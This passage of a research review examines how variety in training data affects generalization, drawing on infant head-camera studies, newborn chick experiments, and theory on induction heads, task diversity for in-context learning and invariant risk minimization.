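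*GlyphBench* (2026) comes closer to testing whether a mixture transfers to new tasks. The researchers trained one copy of a model on 100 game tasks with different rules and rewards, a second on 100 mathematics problems and a third on 100 coding problems. The copy trained on games did best on 31 kinds of reasoning task outside the games. The task counts aren't really comparable, though, because a game can start differently each time while a mathematics problem stays the same, so the games probably supplied far more distinct experience. Games might also teach something useful that mathematics doesn't, regardless of how many kinds of game are included.

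DIVE argues that reinforcement learning increases the benefit of variety. Reinforcement learning after instruction tuning added an average of 4.6 points with one subject area, 3.5 with two, 4.4 with three, and 5.6 with four. These results don't establish a trend, because the gains didn't rise steadily and the number of practice tasks increased along with the number of areas.

Choosing tasks to teach a particular skill can work better than adding more of the tasks at hand. *Language Model Harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers* (2026) trained models to work inside a *harness*, the software that calls a language model and manages what it sees. Training on six kinds of short task transferred only weakly to long, unfamiliar ones, and the models averaged 27.1% on six benchmarks. Models trained on artificial tasks designed to encourage specific behavior averaged 31.0%. However, the researchers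 point out that developers don't always know in advance which behavior they want.

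## What children and newborn animals learn from

People who recommend varied experience for machines often point to children, who can recognize a dog in a photograph, a cartoon or thick fog. They attribute this ability to the rich, open-ended world that children grow up in. This argument assumes that a child's experience is broad. Researchers can now check that assumption using video from cameras worn by children in more than a hundred families.

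### What head cameras record

*SAYCam* (Sullivan, Mei and colleagues, 2021) describes a collection of videos from head-mounted cameras that infants wore for about two hours a week between the ages of 6 and 32 months. The collection has roughly 500 hours of video from three children, according to *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* (2020), an early attempt to train networks on it. BabyView, which appeared in 2024, has sharper video and has grown larger than SAYCam. Shi, Cai and Stefanov (2025), in *Do Blind Spots Matter for Word-Referent Mapping?*, list 493 hours from 28 families and a preschool, and a later release has almost 870 hours.

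The recordings differ greatly from a web dataset. In *The developmental trajectory of object recognition robustness*, Huber, Geirhos and Wichmann (2023) note from earlier camera studies that toddlers see only a few examples of each kind of object, but see them extremely often. A child might see the same three cups thousands of times, whereas ImageNet has about 1,300 pictures per category, mostly of different things. A child's views also come in order, so each moment looks much like the one before.

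Children see each object from a wide variety of views. Tsutsui and Crandall (2021), in *Reverse-engineer the Distributional Structure of Infant Egocentric Views*, recorded children and parents playing with 24 toys and found that the children's views of the toys were more diverse than the adults'. Image classifiers trained on views distributed like the children's generalized better, even to pictures from an ordinary third-person camera. *A solution to generalized learning from small training sets* (2025), which examined eight kinds of object in mealtime videos, proposes that repeated views of individual objects help infants generalize from few examples.

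What children hear seldom matches what they see. Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026), in *EgoBabyVLM*, used CLIP to score how well each utterance in BabyView fits the image at that moment. They then shuffled the utterances, scored them again, and measured the distance between the two sets of scores:

A = JSD(*P* ‖ *Q*).

*P* is the distribution of scores for the real pairs, *Q* is the distribution for the shuffled pairs, and JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. Captioned photographs scored 0.916, instructional videos 0.193, and BabyView 0.012, so by this measure a child's speech and sights match hardly better than random pairs. CLIP may miss some connections, since people often talk about what has just happened or is about to happen, but a model built for video still gave BabyView only 0.059. *Assessing the alignment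 between infants' visual and linguistic experience* (2025), which analyzed 325 hours of speech from 19 families, also found that the two rarely matched.

### How robust children are, and how much they have seen

If human robustness came from accumulating experience, young children should be much less robust than adults. Huber and colleagues tested this on 146 children aged 4 to 15 and nine adults. Each participant saw a picture for 300 milliseconds and pointed to one of 16 icons, such as a bear or a clock. The team changed as many as 35% of the pixels to black or white in one experiment and distorted the picture's outlines in another.

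Children aged 4 to 6 already did better on distorted pictures than networks trained on ImageNet. They made more mistakes than adults, but they did so even on undistorted pictures, often because of a few difficult categories. For example, they recognized only 36% of undistorted clocks, compared with 97% for adults. Distortion lowered the youngest children's accuracy about as much as it lowered adults', relative to each group's score on undistorted pictures.

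The team then estimated how many images a child has seen. A five-year-old has been awake for about 99 million seconds and looks at about 2.56 points per second, which gives a total of 254 million glances. Successive glances often show nearly the same scene, so the team divided this total by 24 for a low estimate and by 3 for a high one. The table shows these estimates, taken from the study's 2022 preprint, alongside the corresponding figures for four networks. The low estimates are best compared with the number of distinct training images, and the high ones with the total including repeats.

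| Observer | Low estimate, or distinct images | High estimate, or total with repeats |
|---|---|---|
| Children aged 4–6 | 11 million | 85 million |
| Children aged 13–15 | 32 million | 259 million |
| ResNeXt | 1.3 million | 115 million |
| BiT-M | 14 million | 420 million |
| SWSL | 940 million | 978 million |
| SWAG | 3.6 billion | 7.2 billion |

SWAG was about as accurate on distorted pictures as the 13- to 15-year-olds, but it had processed about nine times as many images as they had taken glances in their lives. BiT-M, by contrast, was about as robust as a six- or seven-year-old and had seen about as many images as a child of that age, 14 million by the low estimate. The gap in efficiency between models and children therefore depends partly on whether repeated images are counted.

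A child's images and BiT-M's probably differ more in variety than in number. Most of the child's 11 million images show the same few rooms, while BiT-M's 14 million came from thousands of categories.

Children also rely on different cues than networks do. When Huber and colleagues showed them pictures that combined the shape of one thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin, the youngest group went by shape in 88% of the cases where they named either the shape or the texture. Adults did so in 97%, and no network in more than 57%. On distorted pictures, children tended to make mistakes on the same images as adults, while networks made mistakes on different ones. Matching human accuracy therefore doesn't mean that a network has learned to see as people do.

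Children younger than four also recognize objects robustly. In *Fast and robust visual object recognition in young children* (2025), three-year-olds identified objects shown for only 100 milliseconds in sparse or disrupted pictures. The networks in that study matched the children only after training on more examples than a child could experience. *Infants have rich visual categories in ventrotemporal cortex* (2026) reports that brain responses already distinguish categories of objects at two months. These studies show that the experience children learn from doesn't have to resemble a billion web images. Experience may still matter, since a three-year-old has had more than 10,000 waking hours of practice at seeing.

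### Learning words from children's recordings

Training a network on a child's experience is a direct way to find out how much that experience can teach. In *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a CLIP-style model on 61 hours of video and speech recorded from one child between 6 and 25 months of age. The model learned to match many words to the things they named in the child's everyday life, and it could apply some of them to new examples.

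Lin and colleagues trained a CLIP-style model and a caption-writing model on each of four datasets, which had similar numbers of images and utterances. They then gave the models a harder test, in which they had to match words and sentences to pictures, using words from each model's own training data. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Training data | Match between words and images (A) | CLIP-style model | Caption-writing model |
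|---|---|---|---|
| BabyView | 0.012 | 53.6% | 50.5% |
| Ego4D, adults' head-camera video | 0.017 | 50.8% | 49.3% |
| Instructional videos | 0.193 | 56.1% | 51.5% |
| Captioned photographs | 0.916 | 66.5% | 61.9% |

OpenAI's CLIP scored 78.8% on the same kind of test. The models trained on BabyView learned almost nothing that helped them on it, despite having about 14 times as much video as Vong and colleagues' model. Differences between the tests probably explain part of the contrast with that model. Its clearest success was with things from the child's own surroundings, while Lin and colleagues tested with realistic and cartoon pictures from outside the recordings.

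To test whether the poor match between words and images was the cause, Lin and colleagues randomly reassigned captions in the photograph dataset. With 75% of the captions shuffled, the CLIP-style model still scored 61.2%, but with all of them shuffled it fell to 48.8%. So a mismatch can ruin learning, but a model can still learn with many wrong captions if the rest fit well. Children may succeed with such poorly matched speech because they can use pointing, other people's gaze and the sequence of events, which these models can't.

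Children's recordings also teach networks less than photographs do about recognizing objects from images alone. Lin and colleagues' image networks scored about 51% on a group of object-recognition tests when trained on BabyView and 66% when trained on the photographs. The photographs had an advantage, since one of the tests uses pictures from the same collection. But *Human Gaze Boosts Object-Centered Representation Learning* (Schaumlöffel, Roig and colleagues, 2025) cites a similar finding, that training on a tenth of ImageNet worked better than training on 200 hours of head-camera video. To recognize many kinds of object, current networks evidently still need to train on many kinds.

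### Learning about motion and depth from one child

One home contains few kinds of animals but many moving objects. In *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026) trained a network on children's videos to learn about motion, depth and object boundaries.

The network receives two video frames, *f*₁ and *f*₂, taken 150 to 450 milliseconds apart. It sees all of the first frame but only 10% of the second, in small scattered patches, and has to predict the rest. Training minimizes the average of

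‖*f*₂ − *f̂*₂‖²,

where *f̂*₂ is the predicted frame. The first frame shows what everything looks like, so the network can use the few patches from the second to work out how things have moved.

The researchers then get answers from the network without any labeled examples, by changing the input slightly and comparing the predictions before and after. To find the boundary of a cup, for instance, they shift one small patch of the cup. The network predicts that the rest of the cup will move with it and the table will stay still, so the pixels that move belong to the cup. To judge depth, they give the network the views from two side-by-side cameras and measure how far each point shifts between them, because nearer points shift more.

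They trained versions of the network on several sources of video:

- BabyView, with 868 hours from 34 children.
- 132 hours from one child in BabyView.
- Kinetics-400, with about 670 hours of far more diverse internet video.
- A collection of about 7,000 hours from the internet and research datasets.

The BabyView version kept most of the performance of the versions trained on more diverse video. Its tracking of points in real videos was competitive with that of networks trained on labeled examples of the task. It judged which of two points was farther away with more than 90% accuracy, and it found object boundaries about as well as some systems trained on labeled pictures, though not as well as the best one. It also scored close to 100% on most parts of a test of simple physics, such as what happens to an object when a hand pushes it or removes its support.

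The version trained on one child's videos did about as well on most of these tasks, so a sevenfold increase in footage and 33 more children made little difference. This is probably because the properties the network needed to learn about vary constantly in any home, where objects move, hide one another and change distance from the camera. As with the stars and moons, generalization depends on whether the right properties vary, and a single household may supply enough variation in motion and depth.

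The learning method was essential, though. When Aw and colleagues hid equal shares of both frames, performance dropped substantially. V-JEPA2, another video model, did nearly as well on the physics test with its usual training data but much worse when trained on BabyView. The researchers also designed the procedures that turned predictions into answers, so experience alone didn't produce these abilities. The network never learned the names of things, or to keep track of an object after it disappears, which the tests didn't cover.

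### Changing the order of experience

Infants' vision starts out blurry and nearly colorless and improves over the first year. In *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested whether this progression helps a network learn. They changed how the training images looked but added no new objects. Over the first 30% of training, the images gradually went from gray to color and from blurred to sharp. Throughout training, the network also learned to give similar descriptions to neighboring video frames, which usually show the same object from slightly different angles.

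The networks were trained on about 35,000 frames from one SAYCam child, then tested on distorted frames from the same child's videos. The table shows normalized error rates, where lower is better. The "shuffled" networks were trained on the same gray and blurred images in random order, and the "standard" networks had ordinary training.

| Learning method and network | Infant order | Shuffled | Standard |
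|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, vision transformer | 79.0 | 85.5 | 86.9 |
| SimCLR, convolutional network | 77.1 | 86.4 | 85.7 |
| DINO, vision transformer | 76.0 | 81.0 | 79.6 |
| DINO, convolutional network | 80.4 | 100.3 | 91.8 |

The comparison with shuffled images is the most informative because it suggests that order itself matters. Training on blurred images in any order might help, since blur is one of the distortions in the test, but the shuffled version included the same blur and did worse. In a separate experiment with videos of single objects, reversing the gray-to-color order gave worse results than a random order.

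Two of the four networks did slightly better on undistorted ImageNet pictures after standard training than after the infant sequence. One network also recognized 54% of silhouettes after standard training but only 41% after the infant sequence, which is some evidence against the claim that early blur teaches networks to rely on shape. That test used only three categories, so the drop may not mean much.

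Other findings about order are mixed. Indiana University's *Learning from infant perspective* reports that infants' videos change slowly at first and faster as they grow, and that training in this order improves later recognition. Aw and colleagues trained a version of their network on one child's videos in order of age, and it did about as well as it did with the ages mixed. This is evidence that a network can learn from a child's experience in order, though it doesn't show that the order helps.

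### Looking where a toddler looks

A head camera records everything in front of a child, but the child looks closely at only a small part of it. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (Yu, Aubret and colleagues, 2026) used eye-tracking videos of 38 toddlers and their caregivers playing with the same 24 toys for about 15 minutes. The researchers cropped each frame to the area around the person's gaze, then trained networks to represent views close together in time similarly. Afterward, they fitted a simple classifier to test how well each network could tell the toys apart.

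Networks trained on what toddlers looked at scored 86.3%. Cropping around the center of the camera's view gave 83.8%, and cropping around random points gave 73.6%. Using the camera's whole view, as most earlier studies did, gave 78.4%. (In Hill and colleagues' simulated grid, too, much of the benefit of first-person experience came from how the view was framed.)

Training on one toddler's views worked almost as well as training on all the toddlers' views. This is only narrow evidence against the need for many people's experience, because every toddler played with the same 24 toys and the test used those toys too. Adding toddlers therefore added no new objects. A test with unfamiliar toys might have shown a greater benefit from pooling the toddlers' views.

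Toddlers' views were also slightly more useful than adults', apparently because toddlers look longer at an object while holding it. They often turn it as they look, so they see it from several angles. Matching views up to 1.5 seconds apart gave the best results for toddlers' videos, but widening the interval only hurt for adults' videos, probably because adults had often moved on to another toy by then. According to the study's 2024 preprint, even the youngest toddler was already a year old, so the toddlers' gaze was a product of earlier learning that the networks didn't have.

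Schaumlöffel and colleagues tried the same idea on a much larger scale, with about 3,600 hours of video from 931 adults. Few of the videos included eye tracking, so they used a model to predict where the wearer was looking. Training on the area around the predicted gaze raised accuracy on ImageNet from 49.0% to 50.6%, and on breeds of cat and dog from 34.9% to 47.6%. The networks also relied less on the background and more on the object itself, which suggests that changing which part of the scene fills the frame can weaken a shortcut without adding new scenes. Most of the improvements were small, though, and accuracy fell slightly on two easy tests with ten categories each, perhaps because backgrounds are a useful cue there.

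### Chicks raised with one object

Researchers can't ethically restrict a baby's vision to a single object, but they can do this with newly hatched chicks. In *Newborn Chickens Generate Invariant Object Representations at the Onset of Visual Object Recognition* (2013), the psychologist Justin Wood raised chicks for a week in chambers where the only object was a virtual one on a screen, turning back and forth through just 60 degrees. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous object they see and stay close to it. To test whether they recognized it, Wood spent the second week showing them the object from new angles on one screen and an unfamiliar object on another. The chicks generally recognized their object, even from angles at which it looked very different.

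The chick results are the strongest evidence against the idea that robust recognition requires broad experience. The experimenter controlled everything the chicks saw, and they had seen only one object, from a narrow range of angles, in an otherwise empty room. But the results cover only one kind of robustness, recognizing a particular object from a new angle. The chicks were not tested on recognizing a new member of a category or a drawing of one. They also hatched with a visual system that evolution had shaped over a vast range of environments.

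Much of the apparent difference between newborn chicks and neural networks disappeared when both had the same input. In *Controlled-Rearing Studies of Newborn Chicks and Deep Neural Networks*, Lee, Gujarathi and Wood (2021) built a virtual copy of the chicks' chamber and recorded what a simulated animal would see as it moved around. Convolutional networks trained on these images could also recognize the object from new angles. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2023), in *Are Vision Transformers More Data Hungry Than Newborn Visual Systems?*, found the same for vision transformers that learned by matching views close together in time. Unlike the chicks, however, the networks had help from a separate classifier, fitted to labeled images, that read out their answers.

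Chicks learn better from narrow experience when what they see changes smoothly. In *The Development of Invariant Object Recognition Requires Visual Experience With Temporally Smooth Objects* (2018), Justin and Samantha Wood raised some chicks with an object that changed smoothly and others with one that jumped between views. The second group was worse at recognizing the object from new angles. This fits the results with toddlers' videos, where networks also learned from the fact that successive views usually show the same thing.

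### When varied practice helps people

People can still benefit from variety. In a 1978 experiment by Robert Kerr and Bernard Booth, eight-year-olds practiced throwing beanbags at a target. Some always threw from three feet, and others from two and four feet. When both groups threw from three feet, the children who had never practiced at that distance were more accurate.

In *How Variability Shapes Learning and Generalization*, Raviv, Lupyan and Green (2022) review research on many kinds of learning, including languages, categories and motor skills. They find that across these areas, varied practice makes learning harder at first but often improves performance in new situations. Madan and colleagues' networks showed the same trade-off when trained on cars seen from different angles.

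The review distinguishes four kinds of variability, which helps explain why the evidence from children seems contradictory:

- *Numerosity* is the number of different examples. It is low for a toddler with three cups, and the networks trained on children's videos suffered from this when they had to recognize many kinds of object.
- *Heterogeneity* is how much the examples differ. A toddler who turns a cup in their hands sees very different images of it, and Tsutsui and Crandall found that imitating this variety helped machines.
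- *Situational diversity* is the range of surroundings in which learning takes place. One child's home was enough for learning about motion and depth, but nobody has shown that it is enough for learning to ignore backgrounds.
- *Scheduling* is how practice is arranged in time. Going from blurred to sharp images made networks more robust to distortion, while presenting videos in order of the child's age made little difference.

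Of the features of human experience that researchers have tried to copy, continuity in time has the broadest evidence that it helps machines learn. It improved recognition in Cai and colleagues' experiments, the networks trained on toddlers' gaze and chicks' views learned from it, and Aw and colleagues' network depends on it. Looking closely at one object at a time also helps, though usually by only a few points. Researchers have not yet shown that natural speech is a useful teaching signal, since current models learn much more from captions written to describe pictures.

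## What theory says about variety, shortcuts and causes

Experiments can show that variety helped in a particular case, but they seldom explain why, for example, 400 string-rewriting rules were enough for a network and 200 weren't. Theorists approach such questions by studying models and data simple enough that they can work out what training will produce, so each result depends on assumptions that real networks and data may not satisfy.

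### Copying by content or by position

Kawata, Song and colleagues (2025), in *From Shortcut to Induction Head*, studied a task with a built-in shortcut. A small transformer, the kind of network behind large language models, reads a sequence of tokens (symbols from a fixed vocabulary). When a special "trigger" token appears for the second time, the network has to predict the token that followed it the first time.

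In each training sequence, the number of irrelevant tokens before the first trigger equals the number between the answer and the second trigger. This number is the gap, ℓ. The first trigger is at position ℓ + 1, the answer at ℓ + 2, and the second trigger at *T* = 2ℓ + 3, so the answer is always at position (*T* + 1)/2. With a gap of 3, for example, the second trigger is at position 9 and the answer at position 5.

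The network can therefore copy by content, using a mechanism called an *induction head* to find the earlier trigger and copy the token after it. It can also copy by position, ignoring the trigger and copying the token at the halfway point. Both rules give the right answer on every training sequence. But if a test sequence has one irrelevant token before the first trigger and five after the answer, the second trigger is still at position 9 while the answer is at position 3. The positional rule then copies the irrelevant token at position 5.

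Which rule the network learns depends on how varied the gaps are. If *q*_ℓ is the probability of a gap of ℓ, Kawata and colleagues define the *max-sum ratio* as

*R* = max_ℓ(*q*_ℓ/ℓ) / Σ_ℓ(*q*_ℓ/ℓ).

When all gaps from 1 to *K* are equally likely, this simplifies to

*R* = 1 / (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*K*).

The ratio *R* falls as the gaps become more varied. It is 1 with a single gap of 1, 1/2.08 = 0.48 with gaps from 1 to 4, and 1/2.93 = 0.34 with gaps from 1 to 10.

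Kawata and colleagues proved that if *R* is below one threshold, the trained network copies correctly for any two gaps, including unequal gaps that never occurred in training. If *R* is above a second, higher threshold, the network fails on some of those sequences. Both thresholds are roughly inversely proportional to the number of different triggers.

Variety in the gaps favors the general content rule because this network has to learn the positional rule in pieces. It needs one link from position 5 to position 3, another from 7 to 4, and so on, and only sequences with the matching gap strengthen each link. The content rule needs a link from a trigger to whatever token follows it, and sequences of every length strengthen that link. *R* compares the strongest positional link with the content link. The division by ℓ arises because the network spreads its attention evenly at the start of training,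 so each token in a longer sequence gets less of it. Adding triggers works against the content rule, because each trigger needs its own content link, while all triggers share the positional links.

In the formula, *R* also depends on how long the gaps are and how often each one occurs. Ten equally likely gaps from 10 to 19 give *R* = 0.14, compared with 0.34 for gaps from 1 to 10. Reaching 0.14 with gaps that start at 1 would take about 740 different lengths. Making longer gaps more common can also lower *R*. If gaps of 1, 2, 3 and 4 occur 10, 20, 30 and 40% of the time, *R* is 0.25, compared with 0.48 when they are equally common. Kawata and colleagues proved that, among proportions that keep *R* down to 1 divided by the number of triggers, those rising in this way need the least computation per sequence on average.

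In the stars and moons example, variety helped by making the shortcut give wrong answers. Here the shortcut gives right answers throughout training, and variety only makes it harder to learn than the general rule. This is more hopeful because designers don't have to find the shortcut and add examples that contradict it. But the result depends on how the network represents positions. This network treats each position as an unrelated symbol, so it can't learn to halve a number. A network that could do so might learn the whole shortcut at once, and the proof would not apply to it.

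The network in the proof is also very simple. It has one layer, each of its two weight matrices is updated only once, and its input at every position includes the previous token, which an ordinary transformer would have to derive. In a three-layer transformer trained in the usual way, more varied gaps again led to better copying, though the change was less abrupt.

*What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?* (Li and Webb, 2026) reports a similar effect in larger networks trained to complete patterns. After an example such as "dog, cup, cup", which has the pattern ABB, the network sees two new tokens and has to supply the third. The other pattern is ABA. To test whether a network represented the pattern separately from the tokens, the researchers replaced its internal signal for one pattern with the signal for the other and checked whether the answer switched.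 When networks first reached 95% accuracy, this replacement switched the answer 5% of the time with a vocabulary of 100 tokens and nearly always with 500 or more. With 100 tokens, going from 2 patterns to 10 raised that rate from 5% to 95%.

They also added a shortcut by giving each token a fixed role, A or B, throughout training. When the researchers swapped the roles, networks with 100 tokens failed, but networks with a much larger vocabulary still succeeded, even though the shortcut had fitted all their training data. This looks like the effect in Kawata and colleagues' proof, since memorizing the roles of thousands of tokens is presumably harder than learning one rule. A plain network with no attention mechanism showed the same pattern, so the effect doesn't seem to depend on the transformer's design. Networks with small vocabularies also developed the abstract mechanism if training continued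 long after they had become accurate, so variety wasn't strictly necessary.

### How many tasks are enough

The copying network had to learn one task. Language models can also do *in-context learning*, which means learning a new task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (Raventós, Paul and colleagues, 2023) measured how many training tasks a transformer needs before it can learn unseen tasks this way.

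Each task is a list of eight hidden weights, **w**. The transformer sees up to 16 inputs **x**, each with an output

*y* = **w** · **x** + noise,

and has to predict the output for the next input. The researchers drew *M* tasks at random from a bell curve, trained a transformer on endless new examples of those tasks, and then tested it on other tasks from the same curve.

The advantage of such a simple problem is that the best possible strategies are known. If only the *M* training tasks can ever occur, the best estimate is a weighted average of them,

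**ŵ** = Σᵢ *p*ᵢ**w**ᵢ, where *p*ᵢ is proportional to exp[−Σⱼ(*y*ⱼ − **w**ᵢ · **x**ⱼ)² / 2σ²],

so the tasks that best fit the examples count most. (σ² is the variance of the noise.) If any task on the bell curve can occur, the best estimate is *ridge regression*,

**ŵ** = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀ**y**,

where the rows of X are the inputs, **y** lists the outputs and I is the identity matrix. Ridge regression works from the examples alone and needs no list of known tasks.

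Suppose there is one weight instead of eight, the only training tasks have weights of 1 and 3, and a new task has a weight of 2.2. Given enough examples, ridge regression's estimate approaches 2.2, while the first strategy's estimate approaches 3, the nearer of the two training weights. Further examples only move the first strategy's estimate closer to 3.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the first strategy, as if no other tasks existed. With more training tasks, they began to beat that strategy on new tasks, and they came to match ridge regression somewhere between 16,384 and 32,768 training tasks.

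Giving the transformers more examples without adding tasks revealed this threshold. With 1,024 to 16,384 tasks, extra examples moved the predictions further from ridge regression and made them worse on new tasks, but past the threshold extra examples improved them. The result separates the effect of quantity from that of diversity, and it means that a developer who tests whether more data helps may get opposite answers depending on how varied the data already are.

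Past the threshold, the transformers would have had a lower training error if they had relied on the list of known tasks. They generalized because they did not fit the training data as closely as possible. Raventós and colleagues suspect that something in the training process favors the simpler solution.

The threshold depends on the model and how it is trained, as well as on the data. It roughly doubled each time the number of weights defining a task doubled, from 8 to 16 to 32, a modest increase given how quickly the space of possible tasks grows. A smaller transformer had a lower threshold, between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks. Penalizing large weights in the transformer during training also lowered the threshold, but made the predictions less accurate.

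### Which new tasks a model can handle

Raventós and colleagues drew all their new tasks from the same bell curve as the training tasks. In *The Effect of Training Task Diversity on In-Context Learning*, Kwon, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when new tasks come from somewhere else.

Suppose each task has eight inputs. In one family of training tasks, the output depends only on the first two inputs, and in another family only on the next two. No training task uses the last four. A simplified one-layer transformer, trained as well as possible and given long prompts, can provably handle tasks that combine the first four inputs in any way, even though such combinations had zero probability in training. This is a form of compositional generalization.

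Tasks that use the other inputs are a different matter. If new tasks tilt away from the familiar inputs by an angle θ, the average squared error approaches

*q* sin²θ + σ²,

where *q* is the number of familiar dimensions, here 4, and σ² is the unavoidable error from noise. At 30 degrees, a quarter of the variation in the output comes from unfamiliar inputs, and the extra error is 4 × 0.25 = 1. At 90 degrees it is 4, which is all the variation there is, so the model does no better than someone who always guesses zero. Longer prompts don't help. Experiments with a small GPT-2 model, a standard transformer, matched both results.

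In this setting, variety means the number of independent directions that the training tasks cover. A million more tasks that use only the first four inputs would not help with the fifth. Even covering every direction may not be enough. Eight random tasks cover all eight dimensions of Raventós and colleagues' problem, yet their transformers needed more than 16,000 tasks. Kwon and colleagues avoid this gap by assuming an unlimited supply of tasks from each family, so there is no short list to memorize.

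The same analysis shows when variety makes learning faster. Kwon and colleagues compared training on two overlapping families with training on one broad family that covers the same directions. If κ is the fraction of directions that the two families share, the slowest part of training takes

(1 + κ) / (1 + √κ)

times as long with two families. Shared directions come up in both families, so the model learns them first, and the rest then follow quickly. The greatest saving is about 17%, when κ is about 0.17. When the families share nothing, κ = 0, the ratio is 1 and variety gives no speed-up. The trained model can still combine the two families in that case, so faster learning and wider generalization are separate benefits. The formula is an approximation for two families and very small initial weights.

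### Looking for a rule that holds everywhere

In all these results, the network trains on one pool of data. *Invariant prediction* instead keeps data from different environments separate and looks for a rule that works equally well in each.

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, explain the idea with cows and camels. Suppose that in one country 80% of cows stand on green pasture and 80% of camels on sand, and that in another country both figures are 90%. Suppose also that the photographs are poor, so the animal's shape suggests the right animal only 75% of the time. In a third country, which isn't in the training data, only 10% of cows stand on pasture and 10% of camels on sand. If cows and camels are equally common, and shape and background mislead independently, the chance that an animal is a cow is:

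| What the photograph shows | First country | Second country | Third country |
|---|---|---|---|
| A cow-like shape | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Pasture | 80% | 90% | 10% |
| A cow-like shape on pasture | 92% | 96% | 25% |

A model that minimizes its average error on the two training countries will follow the background. It will be right 85% of the time in those countries and wrong 90% of the time in the third. Training on both countries doesn't prevent this, because the background is the better cue in each. But the background's accuracy changes from 80% to 90% between the two countries while the shape's accuracy stays the same, so comparing them shows that the background is the unstable cue.

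Pooling the photographs discards this information. Arjovsky and colleagues point out that researchers routinely shuffle their data, which hides how the data vary from one source to another. Splitting a shuffled dataset in two doesn't recover the information, because both halves have the same statistics.

Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), looks for a representation Φ of the input, such as "the animal's shape", and a classifier *w* that uses it. It minimizes the total error

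Σₑ *R*ₑ(*w* ∘ Φ),

where *R*ₑ is the error in environment *e*, subject to the condition that no other classifier using Φ would do better in any training environment. For the usual measures of error, this means that the average answer for a given value of Φ has to be the same everywhere. Shape meets the condition in the table and pasture doesn't. Ignoring the photograph altogether also meets it, which is why the method has to minimize error as well.

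If this works, it is much better than relying on coverage. Training on data from two countries where cows usually stand on pasture would be enough to prepare a model for a country where they rarely do.

### How many environments it takes

Two countries are enough when the background is the only unstable cue. Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2020) analyzed the case of several unstable cues in *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization*. In their model, the input is a mixture of features. Some have the same relationship to the answer in every environment, while *d* others have a relationship that changes between environments. If the mixture is linear, IRM finds the right rule if and only if there are more than *d* training environments.

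A second unstable cue shows why. Suppose each photograph has a score for greenness and one for shade, with the same scatter in every country. In the first country, cows average +2 for greenness and +1 for shade. In the second, they average +1 and +2. Camels average the negatives of these scores. Neither score is stable, but their sum averages +3 for cows in both countries, so a rule based on the sum passes the test even though it ignores the animal. Adding a third country, where cows average +1 on both scores, makes the rule fail, because the sum there averages only +2. Across all three countries, the only weighted sum with a constant average for cows gives both scores a weight of zero.

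Rosenfeld and colleagues proved that with too few environments, a rule that uses unstable features has a lower training error than the right one, so IRM selects it. They assumed unlimited data from each environment, which means that more photographs from the same countries can't fix the problem. A real photograph may have hundreds of properties that happen to correlate with the animal, and few datasets come from hundreds of distinct environments.

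Arjovsky and colleagues estimated earlier that about *d* − *r* + *d*/*r* environments are enough for *d* measurements and a representation with *r* independent dimensions. For 100 measurements and 10 dimensions, that is 100 environments. They call this estimate pessimistic because two environments were often enough in their experiments.

When the input mixes features nonlinearly, as a photograph does, even a large number of training environments may not help. Rosenfeld and colleagues constructed a rule that uses only stable features when an input resembles one of the training environments, and every feature otherwise. On the training data, it is almost indistinguishable from the right rule, which always uses only stable features. In an environment moderately far from those in training, it behaves like an ordinary model, and if the unstable correlations reverse strongly enough, it gets nearly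 everything wrong. Only training environments that roughly cover the range of possible ones protect against this, and with that coverage ordinary training should work about as well as methods designed to find stable features.

This proof shows that a bad rule can satisfy IRM, but it doesn't show that a network would learn that rule. A rule that behaves one way near each training environment and another way elsewhere seems contrived, and training might favor something simpler. If so, the network would succeed because of that preference for simplicity and not because of IRM.

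### Failure with unlimited environments

Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, found a problem even in the two-cue example. The full method is very hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues proposed a practical version that minimizes

Σₑ [*R*ₑ(Φ) + λ(∂*R*ₑ(*w*Φ)/∂*w*)²], with the derivative taken at *w* = 1.

Φ is the whole prediction and *w* is a single number that multiplies it. The second term is a penalty, weighted by λ. It is zero when scaling all the predictions up or down slightly would not reduce the error in any environment. This is a weaker test than the original, which required that no other way of using Φ would do better.

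The weaker test still finds the right rule with the numbers in the table of cows and camels. Kamath and colleagues changed those numbers so that shape gives the right answer 90% of the time, and background 80% of the time in one training environment and 75% in the other. They tested the models in an environment where background gives the right answer only 10% of the time. The table shows half the average squared error, with the penalty in the practical version strictly enforced. Always predicting zero would give 0.5.

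| How often the background is right | Ordinary training | Full IRM | Practical version |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% (training) | 0.15 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| 75% (training) | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 10% (test) | 0.28 | 0.18 | 0.38 |

The practical version does worse on the test than ordinary training, because it relies even more on the background. Adding training environments doesn't help. As long as the background is right more than 72% of the time in each of them, the method chooses the same rule, however many there are. (All three methods name the same animal in every case here, because shape is the stronger cue. They differ in how confident they are, so this failure is less drastic than following the background outright.)

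Full IRM needs only two different environments to solve this problem, so the practical version fails because its test is weaker, not because the data lack variety. But Kamath and colleagues also proved that the full method can fail even with infinitely many environments. Suppose the share of cows on pasture is exactly 80% at every latitude up to some point, then gradually falls. Pasture would still look like a stable cue in a dataset that included every latitude up to that point. Ruling this out requires assuming that environments change so regularly that any small part of the range determines the rest. With that assumption and a finite number of possible inputs, two environments are almost always enough. Varied data can't establish the assumption, because it concerns environments that nobody has sampled.

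Finite datasets cause a further difficulty because even the right cue will be slightly more reliable in one environment than in another. When Kamath and colleagues made shape predict the label correctly 75.5%, 74.5% and 74.9% of the time in three environments, the strict form of the practical version ignored shape and predicted zero for everything. A milder penalty tolerates small differences, but there is no established way to choose its strength.

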